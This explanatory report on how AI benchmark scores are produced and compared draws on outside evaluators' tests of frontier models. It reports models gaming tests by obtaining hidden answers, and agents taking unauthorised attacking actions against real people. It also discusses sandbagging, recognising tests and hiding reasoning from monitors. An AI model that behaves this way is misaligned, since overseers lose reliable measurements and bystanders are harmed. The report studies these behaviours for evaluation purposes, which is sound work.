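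Lee and Brumley chose a 300-turn limit rather than a spending or time limit because token prices and the speed of a company's service have little to do with a model's skill. They cite ExploitGym, where a two-hour limit gave some models about eight times as many turns as others. But a turn limit also biases scores. OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.5% of attempts on 20 recent browser flaws and calls the figure an artifact of the 300-turn limit. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

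The launch table lists 39.0% for Astra on the same flaws. That is seven times the 5.5% the table lists for Sol, and 3.4 times the 11.5% in the footnote. Astra's system card gives it a lower score, 31.5%. The launch table uses each model's best effort setting, which may explain the difference.

### Full and partial credit

Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long jobs on a desktop computer. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 20.6% in June. The two scores are not comparable, because Astra's includes partial credit and Opus's counts only fully completed tasks.

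XLANG Lab, which published the benchmark in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), built 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints. If the score for task *i* is *sᵢ*, between 0 and 1, and there are *N* tasks, then

partial score = 100 × Σ*sᵢ* / *N*

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1) / *N*.

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim, a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints. If it gets everything right except the amount, it earns 26/27 (96%) of the partial credit but nothing for full completion, which is probably closer to how an employer would judge the work.

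In the same run, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% on partial credit. Counting partial credit can also reverse a ranking. GPT‑5.5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit, at 49.5% to 48.9%, but behind it on full completion, at 13.0% to 18.2%. The choice of scoring method also affects which model looks like good value. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT‑5.5 about $26, so a buyer choosing Opus 4.8 would pay almost three times as much for five more points of partial credit, or 58% more completed tasks.

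Full completion cannot exceed the partial score, so Astra finished at most 72.6% of its tasks. The actual share is a guess. For Opus 4.8 and GPT‑5.5, full completion was 38% and 26% of the partial score, respectively. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports full completion of 21.2% and a partial score of 53.3% for its larger model, a ratio of 40%. These ratios would put Astra's full completion between 19% and 29%, but that is probably too low, because the ratio must approach 100% as the partial score approaches 100%.

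OpenAI also tested Astra on a different set of tasks, using only those in the August release that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports that 82 of the 108 tasks do. It also counts one task as zero because a set-up failure left it without a valid score. In a set of 82, counting one task as zero can lower the average by up to 1.2 points.

Astra's OSWorld 2.0 score is more fairly compared with those of GPT‑5.6 Sol (65.7%) and Claude Opus 5 (70.2%), both measured on the same tasks with partial credit. Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points, a small margin for a test with 82 tasks. OpenAI notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, so this comparison should also exclude OSWorld 2.0 scores from that card.

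### Several attempts

A developer can raise a score by giving the model more tries. If the model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, it fails each one with probability 1 − *p*. When the tries are independent, it fails all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

For a 30% chance per try and five tries, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

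The formula usually overstates the gain on a whole benchmark, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model might have a 60% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average on a single try is still 30%, but five tries raise it only to 49%, because extra tries don't help with tasks it can't solve.

On SRE‑Bench, the reverse-engineering test, GPT‑5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first try and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving every task on each independent try, it would have solved 96% within four. The results are consistent with Sol having about an 81% chance per try on 69% of the tasks and almost none on the others. More tries would therefore have closed little of its gap with Astra, which solved 88.0% on the first try and 99.2% within four.

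The choice between a single-try score and a multiple-try score depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic tests can keep trying until the code works. A lawyer who receives five different memos still has to find the correct one, so the single-try score is more useful. An attacker can often tell when an attack has worked, but failed tries risk discovery, so OpenAI averages single attempts on CVE‑Bench.

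Allowing repeated tries also favours cheaper tiers. Five tries with Luna cost about as much as one with Sol if each try uses the same number of tokens. If each Luna try has an independent 30% chance of success and checking the results is free, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is about 83%, so Sol is better value only if it succeeds more often than that on a single try.

OpenAI's ExploitBench scores give partial credit, counting each of the 16 steps that a model reaches in at least one of five runs. Suppose one run reaches steps 1 to 8, another reaches steps 1 to 6, 9 and 10, and the other three add no new steps. The score is then ten out of 16, or 62.5%, although the first two runs reached only eight steps each. A step that a model reaches in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of counting towards the score.

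Pooling also makes a perfect score weaker evidence of reliability. A model with an independent 60% chance of reaching each step in each run would average 99% when five runs are pooled. Astra's attacks may be very reliable, but its 100% on the original test does not show that they are.

Lee and Brumley pool three runs instead of five, so a step that a model reaches in 30% of runs has only a 66% chance of counting in their results. They collected five runs for Anthropic's models but used three in the main comparison, to match the number for other companies' models. They found that when any run reached the third level on a flaw, about 60% to 80% of runs did. Pooling adds little for steps that a model reaches that often, and most of the gain comes from rare successes.

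### Refusals and fallback models

A model can fail a test because it won't do the task, even if it could. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced cybersecurity work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the results were:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
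| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes filters, but Sol still refuses most of the requests in this set because of its training. OpenAI does not give the number of requests, so the half-point difference may be noise. Part of the extra training for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was meant to make it refuse less.

The jump from 2% to 95% is mostly a change in willingness, so a 1.5% completion rate doesn't mean that Sol lacks the ability to do the other 98.5%. On ExploitBench, Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than GPT‑5.6‑Cyber under the usual limit of 300 turns. Sol also did better at finding flaws and writing reports on them, although OpenAI thinks GPT‑5.6‑Cyber lost points there for shorter reports. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did better on ExploitGym and at finding serious new flaws, so its extra training did improve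 some skills.

A benchmark needs a rule for scoring refusals, and that rule can affect the score more than the model's tier does. If a flagship model refuses 20% of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly, the same run can produce four different scores, depending on the rule.

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 64% |
| Pass them to a fallback model that gets 60% of them right | 76% |
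| Leave them out | 80% |
| Count them as successes | 84% |

The first rule describes a product with no fallback. The last is the rule that OpenAI uses for its tacit-knowledge test in biology.

A score labelled "with fallback" belongs to a pair of models. If the flagship hands over a share *f* of the tasks, the score is

(1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*,

where *a* is the flagship's success rate on the tasks it keeps and *b* is the fallback's rate on the tasks it receives. The label is honest, but a reader cannot work out *a* without knowing *f* and *b*.

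OpenAI handled refusals by Anthropic's Fable models in three ways in a single set of launch tables. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. On ExploitGym, the scores under Fable's name come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI left Fable out of three science tests because Fable refused most of the questions. Each choice is defensible, but the scores in Fable's column come from more than one product.

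Refusals can also reverse the order of tiers. A flagship model with strict safeguards may score below a cheaper model with lighter ones, at least in biology and cybersecurity. Such a result would show what the public can get from each model but would be a poor guide to which one is more dangerous once someone gets around the safeguards.

### Elicitation and lower bounds

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best possible performance. Methods range from better instructions and more time to extra training. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because any test may fall short of that best performance.

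Test successes are stronger evidence about a model's ability than failures. A model that exploits a flaw without help or cheating can exploit that flaw, however clumsy the test was, but when a model fails, either the model or the test may be at fault. Poor elicitation therefore does little to weaken high ratings, which rest on successes, and much more to weaken findings that rule out a capability, which rest on failures.

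For a test with a numerical threshold *T*, a measured score *s* supports a rule-out only if

*s* + *g* < *T*,

where *g* is the amount that better elicitation would add. Nobody knows *g* exactly, so a rule-out is safest when the score is very far from the threshold. Sol won 13.7% of its DNA design comparisons against a threshold of 90%, and *g* would have to exceed 76 points to change the conclusion. On the capsid test, an improvement of 0.071 would be enough. OpenAI's main cyber test for the Critical level has no numerical threshold, so the margin there is a matter of judgement.

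The ARC‑AGI‑3 result shows that *g* can be large, since two settings nearly tripled the score of a model that was already on sale. That mistake is unlikely to have affected all of OpenAI's safety results, because its ExploitBench runs, for example, retained the models' reasoning. Other omissions could still matter, and the lack of extra training is probably the most important.

GPT‑5.6‑Cyber is a partial check on this. OpenAI tested it and concluded that it was below Critical, which supports its July conclusion that Sol was too. But OpenAI also used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 component that together could defeat one of V8's main protections. OpenAI had reported no complete chain of exploits from Sol in July, and the August result was not a complete attack on a browser either. OpenAI also does not say how much its researchers guided the work. Still, the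 result suggests that a month of further work brought out abilities close to the Critical threshold.

Developers have an incentive to use strong elicitation in launch tests because it raises the scores they can publish. OpenAI's launch table, for example, uses each model's best score at any effort setting. The incentive is reversed in safety tests, where weak elicitation makes it easier to rule out a dangerous capability. It is therefore useful to check whether the safety tests used at least as much effort, time and software support as the launch tests.

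*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a checklist called STREAM. Many reports gave basic information about elicitation, but not enough for readers to judge whether the results came close to a model's true ability. The paper also recommends that developers publish in advance what evidence would make them raise their estimate of a model's risk, which would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

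### Which scores developers publish

Choosing the best of several results raises a score much as extra attempts do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this effect on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers. The site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the companies that benefited most.

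In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. The researchers also entered their own variants on the real site and found that a company could gain from entering several even when the underlying models were identical.

A company can also pick a different model for each test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" in this way. *GardenBench* (2026) lists selective publication as a known problem in AI testing and notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported.

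*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release. It found that developers reported little on social effects, and that their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined.

Other evidence is more favourable to developers. Epoch AI compared companies' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. Anthropic reported 74.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, and Epoch measured 73.2%. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch measured 71.7%. Across these two and five other models, mostly from 2025, the companies' figures averaged only 0.6 points higher, which is well within the noise. This suggests that the published numbers were accurate, but the comparison doesn't show which tests the companies left out.

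*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to testing for omissions. It estimated models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and ten that they had not. If developers were tuning their models to the reported tests or hiding bad results, models should look better on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect. It also counted a benchmark as reported if a leading developer had used it even once.

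Developers also publish results in which their models score below competitors' models. In OpenAI's launch tables for Astra, the model scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, while all three Claude models in that row score above 63%. Astra also trails a Claude model on both FrontierCode scores and on two indexes from Artificial Analysis. The page calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, but lists it fourth of the six models on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index.

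Those tables are not a neutral sample either. Many rows come from OpenAI's internal tests, and the long-context section has no scores for competitors. Google's only entry is Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its fast and inexpensive line, so the tables do not compare Astra with a Google flagship. The scores a developer publishes are probably close to what it measured, but its choice of tests and competitors deserves more suspicion.

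### What a comparable score needs

Whether GPT‑6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on Terminal‑Bench‑Science depends on which GPT‑6 Astra score its nine-point gain is added to. Anthropic listed the older model at 68.1%, which would put the new one at about 77%, ahead of Fable's 74.6%. OpenAI's figure for the older model is 64.6%, which would put the new one at about 74%, narrowly behind Fable. Neither company has published enough detail to explain the discrepancy.

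In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of published test results, 78% of the results leave out at least one relevant detail of the set-up, most often the limit on output length or the settings for generating text. Even a model's name may not show which version was tested. From August, two versions of GPT‑5.6 Sol were in use at once, and OpenAI had to distinguish them by month.

The table lists the facts that make a score comparable, with the information that OpenAI's launch page gives for Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

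| Fact | Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT‑6 Astra at launch |
| Reasoning effort | Best result at any setting, which OpenAI does not name |
| Harness and tools | OpenAI's research environment or API, without further detail |
| Limits on turns, time or spending | Not given |
| Test version and tasks | Release of 8 August 2026, offline set |
| Credit rule | Partial credit |
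| Number of attempts and how they combine | Not given |
| Treatment of refusals and fallback models | Not given |
| Margin of error | Not given |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI |

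## What outside evaluators find

Five outside organisations tested GPT‑5.6 Sol around its release, and they did not always agree with OpenAI or with one another. METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests for several kinds of risk. Irregular specialises in hacking, SecureBio in biological risk, and Apollo Research in models that deceive their users or testers.

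### Access and terms

The public version of a model is poorly suited to tests of dangerous abilities because its safeguards block many of the requests. OpenAI therefore gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one that refuses less, along with Sol's unedited reasoning. SecureBio tested a railfree version and two checkpoints (copies of a model saved during development) with the biology filters turned off. In April, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two GPT‑5.5 checkpoints, one similar to the launch model and one that refused fewer cyber requests.

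METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR could freely publish anything based on information that is now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. For this reason, METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

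That right matters even if OpenAI never used it, because readers couldn't tell whether a conclusion had been blocked. But OpenAI might have shared less without it. METR received answers to a questionnaire about risk and reports of internal incidents, which few outsiders see.

Government testers also depend on developers' cooperation. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. OpenAI's system card summarizes the findings of AISI, Irregular and Apollo on Sol, so the company had some choice over what to include.

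All five evaluations covered Sol, not Terra or Luna, so they gave no outside check on OpenAI's risk ratings for the two cheaper models.

### METR's time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. One way to write such a curve is

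probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. A long horizon does not mean that a model can be left alone with work of that length, since it still fails half the time.

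Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

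| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far beyond those tasks.

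The formula shows why the estimate can move so far. With *β* at 1, a model that passes half of its eight-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours. If a different scoring rule raises its pass rate on those tasks to 95%, the horizon becomes 152 hours, with no change in the model's behavior. Excluding the cheating attempts does not solve the problem, because it left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks.

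The figure that counts cheating as failure is the most useful of the three for a customer, who wants the job done by permitted means. It may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had not found a shortcut. The figure that counts cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do. METR considers none of the figures robust.

METR based its judgement that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

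AISI is also running out of long tasks. It estimates time horizons for cyber work at 80% reliability and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT‑5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview then clearly exceeded that trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT‑5.5 fully solved five of them under the token limit and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. AISI could therefore tell that the models had improved but not by how much.

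### Cheating in other tests

AISI's results on cheating differ from METR's. According to OpenAI, AISI found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in its agentic cyber tests, slightly less often than GPT‑5.5, which did so in 15%. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so neither AISI's rate nor METR's is a fixed property of Sol.

More than one tester has found this problem, and in more than one model. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI suggests that Sol's behaviour may come from training it to be persistent, which can lead it to pursue a task by means the testers did not allow. If that is right, persistence helps a model finish long tasks but also makes its scores on them harder to trust.

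Cheating can also affect systems and people outside the test. During one impossible task, Sol ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at AISI. The institute later disclosed a more serious incident, in which AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an attack that nobody had authorised, along with changes to make its test environment more secure.

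### UK AISI's simulated networks

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network. A complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT‑5.5 in 2 of 10.

With so few attempts, chance could produce a sizeable gap. Fisher's exact test measures how large a part chance might play. The two models had nine successes in 20 attempts altogether. If they were equally good, the nine successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts, and the probability that Sol got exactly *k* of them would be

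C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are 167,960 possible arrangements. Sol has seven successes in 5,400 of them, eight in 450 and nine in 10, which makes 5,860 in total, or 3.5%. A gap this large in GPT‑5.5's favour is equally likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.07. That is suggestive evidence that Sol was better, though it falls short of the usual standard of 0.05.

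The comparison is also sensitive to the figure for GPT‑5.5, because AISI's results for that model on the same range have varied.

| GPT‑5.5's successes | Where the figure appeared | *p*-value against Sol's 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 system card, April | 0.02 |
| 3 of 10 | AISI's post on the pace of progress, May | 0.18 |
| 2 of 10 | OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 system card, July | 0.07 |

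Neither AISI nor OpenAI explains the changes. A newer checkpoint may be one cause. In the May post, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it tested first, and warned that such updates can change its estimates. A larger token budget could also help, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and finds that models would probably improve with more.

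Chance is a simpler explanation, because a model with a true success rate of 20% will score one, two or three out of ten about 77% of the time. Chance also better explains the drop from three to two, since a newer checkpoint or a bigger budget should usually have raised the score. If the three figures came from separate and comparable sets of runs, GPT‑5.5 succeeded in 6 of 30 attempts, and the *p*-value against Sol's 7 of 10 falls to about 0.006. That would be strong evidence of a real improvement, but AISI would have to publish the individual runs to confirm it.

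Sol also did better than GPT‑5.5 on AISI's other tests, but the results are not conclusive. Sol scored 95% on expert-level hacking puzzles and GPT‑5.5 scored 85%, each with a margin of error of about ten points or more. Neither model finished a second range, Doing Life, which has some extra protections. Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts, and GPT‑5.5 did so in one.

AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security once it was given access and told to do so. In April, AISI had said only that GPT‑5.5's result "may indicate" such an ability. Both ranges were smaller and simpler than a real company's network, and nobody was defending them.

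### How large a step Sol was

OpenAI called the GPT‑5.6 models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". Irregular found Sol on a par with GPT‑5.5 or slightly stronger, based mainly on FrontierCyber, its benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in current commercial software and hardware. Irregular doesn't plant flaws in the targets, so some challenges may have no known solution.

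Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT‑5.5 solved 11 of 205. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a later run in which Sol and the next flagship model attempted the same 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT‑5.5, first run | GPT‑5.6 Sol, first run | GPT‑5.6 Sol, later run | GPT‑6 Astra, later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 5 of 80 | 10 of 77 | 15% | 30% |
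| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4 of 67 | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 5.4% | 9.6% | 15.0% | 38.1% |

In the first run, Sol's success rate was 1.8 times GPT‑5.5's, but the difference was only four percentage points. If the two models were equally good and the challenges were independent samples, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Sol found serious new flaws in widely used systems, but GPT‑5.5 had also found the most severe of them. Irregular's other tests showed almost no gap. On CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage attacks, Sol averaged 28%, about three percentage points more than GPT‑5.5.

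OpenAI's description and Irregular's can both be fair to Sol, because they draw on different tests. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol was clearly better at turning known flaws into exploits, and results from AISI's range offer some support. Irregular's challenges also require a model to find the flaw and deal with the defences of a finished product, and Sol improved less on those. OpenAI's phrase is harder to defend for the whole family, since Terra only matched GPT‑5.5 on ExploitGym and Luna scored below it.

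In the later run, GPT‑6 Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34, a much larger gain than the disputed one from GPT‑5.5 to Sol. Astra also averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for Sol.

Sol's rate on FrontierCyber rose from 9.6% to 15.0% between the two runs. Irregular used a later snapshot of the benchmark for the second run, which may have contained different challenges, so only results from the same run are comparable. The difficulty labels are also unreliable, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular assigns the labels by predicting difficulty, and a challenge that looks difficult to a person may not be difficult for a model.

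### SecureBio's results

In biology, OpenAI's results closely match those of outside evaluators. SecureBio's best configuration of Sol scored 53.5% on its virology test, compared with the 55.5% OpenAI reports. The two-point difference equals seven of the 350 questions in OpenAI's set, well within the margin of error. The two organisations may also have tested slightly different versions of the model. Because the scores are so close, OpenAI's is unlikely to have depended on an unusual set-up.

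Sol's progress was uneven, however. On World‑Class Bio, another SecureBio test, it scored 68.3% and GPT‑5.5 scored 59.7%. On ReproBAIT, which has an agent rebuild published biological AI models from scientific papers, Sol's railfree version scored 85% and GPT‑5.5 scored 82%. The gain of about nine points on questions and three on practical computer work suggests that Sol's knowledge improved faster than its ability to use it.

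SecureBio concluded that GPT‑5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. These experts are a different group from the novices in OpenAI's definition of High capability. SecureBio also found weaknesses in the model's judgement, communication and handling of risk.

### Zero Energy and other recent government tests

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, the range had strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models had to take administrative control of the research systems. AISI had expected no model released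 in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT‑6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT‑6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs are enough for a firm conclusion when the results are this uniform, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

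The five hours in Engadget's headline was the time of the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT‑6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT‑6 Astra. The newer model's token prices were 20% lower, which alone would have cut $429 to about $343 at list prices. The rest of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or cheaper kinds of token.

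Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A set-up error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details.

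The last point means the models did not have to break into the network from outside, though AISI had intended them to. This advantage doesn't easily explain why both Astra models succeeded and Sol failed, if Sol had it too. AISI plans to correct the error and test models from both inside and outside the network.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities and plans to run other companies' models on the range. Better software around the model, a bigger budget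 or a human guide could improve the result.

These reports use "hardened" in different ways. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT‑6 Astra on fully hardened targets, while AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network. Both findings can be correct, because Irregular tested individual products and AISI tested a whole network with some protections missing. The AISI result comes closer to the second part of OpenAI's Critical definition, which covers complete attacks carried out from only a broad goal. It also supports the rating OpenAI gave Astra in September.

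These results cover two flagship models and one former flagship, so a run of GPT‑6.2 Sol, OpenAI's everyday model, would be particularly useful.

Governments also test open-weight models, whose safeguards a user may be able to remove. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI before its planned open-weight release in July, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. In a separate comparison, AISI found that the open models GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Luna's lag behind GPT‑5.4 was 113 days, close to the short end of that range. AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

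### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo looked for signs of this detection in the models' written output. It found that Sol mentioned being in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT‑5.5 checkpoint.

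The lower figure could be good news or bad. The share of samples in which a model mentions the test is

*v* = *a* × *s*,

where *a* is the share in which it recognises the test and *s* is the share of those in which it writes this down. Sol's 16% could mean that it recognised 20% of the tests and mentioned four-fifths of them. It could equally mean that it recognised 80% and mentioned one-fifth. Apollo can observe only *v*.

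The figure for GPT‑5.5 has changed as well. In April, OpenAI reported that Apollo had found a rate of 22.1% for a checkpoint of that model. Sol's rate is six points below that figure and 27 points below the newer one. The checkpoint, the tests or the grading may have changed, and OpenAI does not say which.

OpenAI's own measurements do not show a fall. The company found slightly more metagaming in Sol than in GPT‑5.5. Metagaming is its term for a broader habit in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Some tests look more artificial than others, and AISI detected awareness of being tested in 3.2% of samples in one of its sabotage evaluations and 9% in another.

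Deliberate concealment seems unlikely to explain most of the drop in Apollo's figure. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT‑5.5. AISI found that Sol could not yet reliably sustain hidden reasoning without detection. But *s* can be low without deliberate concealment, because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

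Recognizing a test also does not always help a model. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. In another, Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer incorrectly, but Sol's accuracy did not drop. These results give some reassurance that Sol's capability scores are not artificially low.

Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported it, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried by a future model that seemed much better behaved, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable for Sol, but it also means that a clean result from a later model would be ambiguous. METR says testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell good behaviour from concealment, and an ordinary evaluation before release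 does not provide it.

### Why general rankings disagree

In late November 2026, three well-known rankings had three different leaders.

| Ranking | What it measures | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT‑6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Average of nine tests | 1st (65) | 2nd (62) | 60 |
| Arena, overall | Votes by users | 7th (1503) | Not in the top ten | 1st (1527) |
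| GDPx | Difficult professional tasks | 2nd (16.4%) | 1st (19.3%) | 5th (10.9%) |

Fable had overtaken Carbon that month on the Artificial Analysis index, which rewards correct answers and finished work, as PYMNTS reported.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, measures people's preferences using Elo ratings based on users' blind votes. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives margins of error of about ten points for the ratings of Carbon and Fable. Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable is therefore probably real, but it means people would prefer Carbon's answer only about 53% of the time.

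Arena separates tiers poorly. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google's small model, was rated 1490, so users would choose Fable over it about 52% of the time, although Fable costs more than five times as much per token. Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model, had the same rating as Fable 5.2. Most questions people ask on such a site are probably too easy to reveal a flagship's extra ability. On Arena's agent ranking, Fable led clearly and GPT‑6.2 Astra came seventh.

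GDPx uses only tasks that are difficult for the best models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis built with 14 specialist partners. They cover 11 fields in which the firm expects frontier AI to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. When the benchmark launched, the best model scored 12%. Astra's lead over Fable is less secure than the ranking suggests, because it is about the same size as the standard error of each score, which is nearly three points with 206 tasks.

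Kan and colleagues say that safeguards also lowered the scores of Fable and Astra on GDPx, so they published a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider either ranking defensible, since a refusal makes a model less useful but is little evidence of how intelligent it is. Gemini 4 Neon, Google's middle tier, did best in biology, which they attribute to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refusing more often.

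A buyer can choose the ranking closest to its own work. Arena suits a company that wants a pleasant chatbot, while GDPx is more relevant to one that designs chips. None of the three rankings measures danger, and GDPx's biology scores would be an especially misleading measure of it because of the refusals.

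## Human trials and results outside the test

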